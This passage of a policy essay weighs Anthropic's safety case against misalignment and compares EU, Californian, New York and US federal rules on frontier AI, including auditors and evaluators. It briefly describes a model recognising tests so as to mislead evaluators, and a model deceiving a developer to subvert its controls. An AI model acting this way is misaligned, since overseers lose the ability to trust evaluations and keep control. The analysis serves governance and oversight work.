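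The most important claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
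- Anthropic's assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

Each of these conclusions is weaker than the one they support, so the strength of the combined case depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20 per cent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 per cent. Someone who started with even odds and treated the four as separate evidence would arrive at a probability of about 2 per cent. If all four reflected the same observation, that the models behave well when people examine them, the probability would stay close to 20 per cent.

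Anthropic's evidence about its earlier models probably overlaps with its assessment of the new ones, because it comes partly from similar assessments. A model that recognised when it was being tested could mislead both. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

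The other protections don't fully make up for this. Anthropic thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has unknown pervasive misalignment. If that means 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.8 per cent if the four arguments are read as independent and 8 per cent on the other reading. These are not Anthropic's numbers, and it might reject both, but readers can't tell from its wording which is closer to its view.

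It also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has not missed an important way for things to go wrong. No test can establish this. The best evidence is that many knowledgeable people with different interests, most of them outside Anthropic, have looked for a gap and failed to find one.

The document is still much more useful than a bare assurance, because a critic can see which claim the conclusion most depends on and challenge it. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude, though Claude is not an independent judge of whether it is misaligned. The verdict is the weakest part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Outsiders know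 that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would stop.

### Whether limits should be numbers

People who want numerical limits point out that numbers state how much risk may remain, allow comparison with other dangers, and can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays the same, its builders have to explain why. A prediction of a "significant" increase is harder to test because "significant" could mean almost any amount.

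According to Littlewood and Strigini, some experienced safety engineers think that nobody can calculate the probability of a design fault, and that demanding such figures wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. Others accept that extreme reliability can't be proven and use this to defend certification based on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. If a calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system, they count that as a benefit of the method.

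A company is more tempted to delude itself about risk when it wants to sell the product it is assessing. In the five-factor example, it could bring the result below a limit of 1 in 10,000 by choosing slightly more optimistic ranges, and no outsider could prove it wrong. A written argument can be just as self-serving, as the Nimrod safety case was. But an inspector can more easily check a claim that a filter covers all traffic than a claim that 100 people a year would attempt an attack.

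Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use risk thresholds to inform decisions and capability thresholds to trigger them. The estimates published since 2024 support their caution. Experts gave very different figures even after discussing the same scenario, and Murray and colleagues do not want anyone to base decisions on their own estimates. But a risk threshold can inform a decision only if someone has set one, and Anthropic has given its conclusions about risk in words that do not set a threshold.

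Any numerical threshold also has to be one that the evidence can show a developer has met. Suppose a regulator applied the limit of 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk that AI adds in Righetti's scenario. His central estimate of that added risk, without safeguards, is about 0.9 per cent a year. Safeguards would have to remove about 99.9 per cent of it, or 99.99 per cent if the true figure were near the top of his range.

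Estimates this rough can more easily show that a model fails than that it passes. Without safeguards, the model in Righetti's scenario would exceed the limit even if his estimate were a hundred times too high. To show that the model was safe with safeguards, a developer would have to demonstrate that the safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 determined attackers, including those who use methods nobody has tried yet.

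A regulator could ask for less precision. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to place each risk in a band spanning whole orders of magnitude, with the assumptions written out. A developer might be able to show that a risk belongs in one band rather than in a band two or three steps higher. Jackson and colleagues review work that would combine such estimates with absolute prohibitions on a few outcomes, so that not everything depends on a probability.

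Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest options when the evidence cannot show that a system is as safe as people want. Society can refuse to use the system or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least until there is more experience with the system. They regarded the second option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

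## What the law requires and who judges the developer's case

None of the European and American laws described here sets a numerical limit on the risk from an AI model or makes a developer wait for official approval before release. The European Union comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers, because those that sign its code of practice promise to go ahead only if they can justify the remaining risk. California and New York mainly require disclosure. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, and the main bill in Congress would make the government prove its case to keep a model suspended.

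| Instrument | What the developer must show | To whom | By what standard | Before which step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Why systemic risks are acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | The developer's own criteria, plus a safety margin | Sale in the EU | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
| California's SB 53 | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | The public, and a state office for internal use | No limit on risk; statements must not be materially false | Release | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
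| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | No limit on risk | Release | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House accord | That its controls work | An outside auditor and a board committee | None specified | None | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | For the largest developers, adequate safeguards | A licensed verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | None; assessment is continuous | Daily fines for violations; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk |
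| Anthropic's draft bill | Test results and an outside evaluation | A registered evaluator and the public | No limit on risk short of an imminent catastrophe | None; evaluation is periodic | Suspension if the government persuades a judge |

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer must substantiate the argument, and the stricter rules apply unless it persuades the Commission. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but only on the question of which rules it must follow.

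Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a procedure for deciding this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

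A signatory must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable tiers of risk based on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the model later improves, tests understate its abilities or people get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead.

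Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer considers a model unacceptable once it gives novices a 10 per cent chance of making a weapon, and that tests of a new model produce an estimate of 4 per cent. If later improvements could double this figure, and real effects have tended to be 30 per cent larger than test estimates, the developer should compare 10.4 per cent (4 × 2 × 1.3) with its limit, and the model fails. If the developer expects improvements to raise the figure by only half, the result is 7.8 per cent and the model passes. The developer chooses both the limit and the margin, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the Commission challenges those choices.

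A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time its model goes on sale. In it, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and set out the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI commits to the same in the framework it wrote for regulators. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one on time. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

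Under the code, a signatory that cannot justify a risk must withhold the model, so the burden of proof starts with the developer. But the signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree with its justification, and the burden largely shifts to the Commission if it wants to intervene. The Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can require the developer to reduce a risk.

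The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but the proposal left the systemic-risk duties on general-purpose models in place.

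### How California settled for disclosure

California's legislature had earlier considered a rule much closer to affirmative safety. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would originally have exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if the developer determined before training that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. A later draft required safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, legislators changed this to "reasonable care".

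The earlier test, assurance, concerns what a developer can show about the result, while the later test, care, concerns how the developer behaves. A developer that followed good practice but remained unsure whether its model was safe might fail the first and pass the second. The August changes also restricted the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill, and convened a working group whose report led to SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

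The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. When they release one, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

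SB 53 doesn't require the framework to achieve any particular level of safety. A developer could set a high threshold for danger, describe weak safeguards and still comply, provided it was honest and did what it described. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

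The duty to comply with the published framework turns a company's promise into a legal obligation. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, it published the change before the release, though SB 53 would have allowed it to wait until after.

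A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained, in criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the framework was weaker and contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, which is understandable, since a company that updates its methods every few months doesn't want each departure from an old plan to become an offence. But the company's staff may then work from a different document than the one a court can enforce.

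SB 53 is stricter about comparisons with rivals' models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people could already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger by showing that another company's model gives the same answers.

The incident rules are narrower. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the model had deceived OpenAI to subvert the company's controls, and if that deception had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Employees can partly fill this gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety when they report a specific and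 substantial danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### New York's amended law

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule in June 2025, a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law drops this prohibition and largely follows California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists other agreed changes, including lower penalties, a $500 million revenue threshold in place of one based on computing costs, and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

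Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California, New York will require a transparency report no later than a model's release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt. New York will require developers to report accidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Neither state can refuse a model because its developer has failed to show that it is safe.

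### Four layers of control and no penalty

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
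- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

These layers resemble the checks a bank runs on its accounts. They could catch a filter that someone forgot to switch on, for example, because the internal team would be looking for that. But an auditor can confirm that every control works as designed without asking whether the design leaves an acceptable risk. The accord sets no limit on risk, and a company that ignores a bad audit faces no penalty.

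It originally had no dates either. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that by 31 December they will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for settling the standards they would check.

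Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord instead relies on the companies and whoever they hire.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei signed the accord, then asked for much more in an essay he published on 30 November. He lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait before a stronger model may help build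 its successors.

Under the fifth principle, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. This would turn an if-then commitment into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the principle as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. If legislators wrote it that way, a company that couldn't show it had met a threshold would have to stop. If they instead required the government to show that safeguards had fallen behind, the company could continue when the evidence was inconclusive. The principle is compatible with either rule, so legislators would have to specify which one applies.

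Mowshowitz supports the required assessments but cannot see how to write the rule to stop a reluctant company from satisfying it with an empty report. Others object that Amodei still rejects a pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is narrower, on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to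 committee the same day.

The bill has three tiers, based on spending and revenue as well as computing power. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A start-up that had raised billions but sold little could fall into this tier and still be too small for California's main rules. Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department.

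That official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This restriction is odd because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, and Congress would have to amend the act to cover a dangerous model trained with less than the threshold.

The verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both (B > pH in the notation used earlier). This sets a standard for residual risk, which California and New York lack, but the permitted risk grows with the expected benefit. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass, because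 its expected harm is $100 billion, even though its risk is 1,000 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons.

The bill is also less clear than SB 53 about whether help already available from a rival's model counts. For weapons, it counts only assistance that is "not publicly available". If a competitor has already published a model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds no catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. A court might reject that argument, because another clause excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. Congress could remove the doubt by using the same wording in both clauses.

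A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but failing the verifier's test would not by itself take a model off the market. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order".

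Suppose the evidence cannot settle whether release is worthwhile, as in the invented example of B and H. A careful verifier would have to report that it could not confirm that the benefits outweigh the risk. But the Secretary could not show that the risk outweighs the benefits, let alone that the catastrophe was imminent, so the model would stay on sale. A developer that violated its duties towards the verifier could owe up to $1 million a day, but only an emergency order could stop the model.

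### The dispute over Anthropic's draft and state law

Anthropic had been offering members of Congress its own draft bill, which became public in October. It resembles the FRONTIER Act, except that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

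Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of trying to trade away important state laws for transparency and little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He thought the weakness on shutdowns could be defended, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a power to shut down its models.

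Anthropic had recently experienced such a power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the company halted access to two models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The fear of abuse is therefore reasonable, but a company regulated by a law is badly placed to decide how hard that law should be to use.

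Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That would be a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic wants that lower bar, the draft's wording needs to change.

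The dispute over state AI laws predates both bills. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on such laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those that impose "undue burdens". Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and national standards for incident reports would make the reports easier to compare. But overriding state laws removes existing duties, and a federal replacement would take time to come into force. The FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year to publish their federal frameworks.

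The act would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors are targeting the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its own draft to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. By late November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

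The sponsors may be moving the same way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws and add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress meets. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass.

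### The company as judge

For now, the developer usually judges its own case. It has the best access to the model and often the most expertise, and only its staff can stop a dangerous process within minutes. OpenAI halted its training run in September without having to persuade anyone first. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have up to three days just to refer a problem, so no outside judge can replace the developer's own monitoring.

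The company also profits from judging its own model safe. A board committee helps if its members have no stake in a launch and can get information without going through the executives who want to launch. But directors owe duties to the company, and most of the people a model endangers are not shareholders. Legislators can improve the company's judgment by punishing false statements and protecting staff who report problems, as California does, but they cannot make the company independent.

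### The auditor the company pays

An outside auditor is more independent, though how much more depends on who chooses and pays it. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for what she sees as a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is a good one, even though her own firm sells AI assessments and would gain from accreditation rules.

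Anthropic's ban on payments tied to the result would prevent the crudest corruption, but an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract. An auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the accord would lose a sixth of its income if one dismissed it. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having financial interests in each other, but still lets the developer pay for the audit.

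Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, thinks revocable licences would keep verifiers honest. Under the bill, a verifier must lose its licence if models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers an incentive to report weaknesses. The incentive works best for failures that are frequent and do limited damage, such as filters that stop working. If the first visible failure might be a catastrophe, a verifier could keep its licence for years through luck.

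Expertise is a harder problem, because the Commerce Department would have to find a verifier's methods adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation before licensing it, and nobody yet has methods that can do this for the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that another proposed federal framework relies on measurements that do not exist and would leave a government centre to develop them with the firms being measured. If the department applied the licensing standard literally, it might license nobody, so it would have to accept something weaker to create a working market.

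### The evaluator inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer over a long period, with access like an employee's. They can see training data, internal forecasts and unreleased models, so they may notice a problem that an annual auditor would miss. They can also talk with staff and learn which results were surprising.

Anthropic committed in September to working with such evaluators and has begun to do so, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the promise was excellent but that neither company has fully kept it. He writes that the developers have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee would see, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

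METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic is the fullest public record of what deep access can achieve. The arrangement helped METR discover something unwelcome, but the company's redactions made it much harder for anyone else to check the finding. METR also had no power to stop or slow the work it was examining.

Evaluators who need a company's goodwill to get access have a reason to soften their criticism, even if the company doesn't pay them. Those who spend months beside its engineers may also come to share the engineers' assumptions. A legal right of access would deal with the first problem, and rotating the evaluators would reduce the second. Bullock credits Anthropic's draft with continuous auditing and better access than the FRONTIER Act provides, but he thinks the draft's access rules conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches.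 If he is correct, Congress would have to define the right of access more carefully.

### A regulator able to refuse

Only a regulator can hold a developer to a result it disputes. A regulator can also have information about attacks that no company has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons, and secure computing environments among capabilities that private companies cannot replicate.

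The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the bodies described here, but it uses them after a developer has decided to proceed. California's emergency services office receives summaries and has no power to refuse a model. A regulator that could refuse a model would need enough staff to recognise a bad argument, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX. It would also need independence from politicians who want to help a national champion or hurt a disfavoured company.

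The June restrictions on Anthropic show that the US government can already force a company to withdraw a model under a law written for another purpose. A company facing such an order has no published safety standard to meet and cannot know what evidence would allow it to offer the model again. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring written findings, conditions for lifting the order, and a hearing with appeal to the courts.

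Those protections can exist even when the government does not have to prove danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but it must give reasons, follow published rules and answer to the courts. Congress could apply the same arrangement to the few models above a high capability threshold, with a deadline for each decision so that officials could not block a model by failing to answer.
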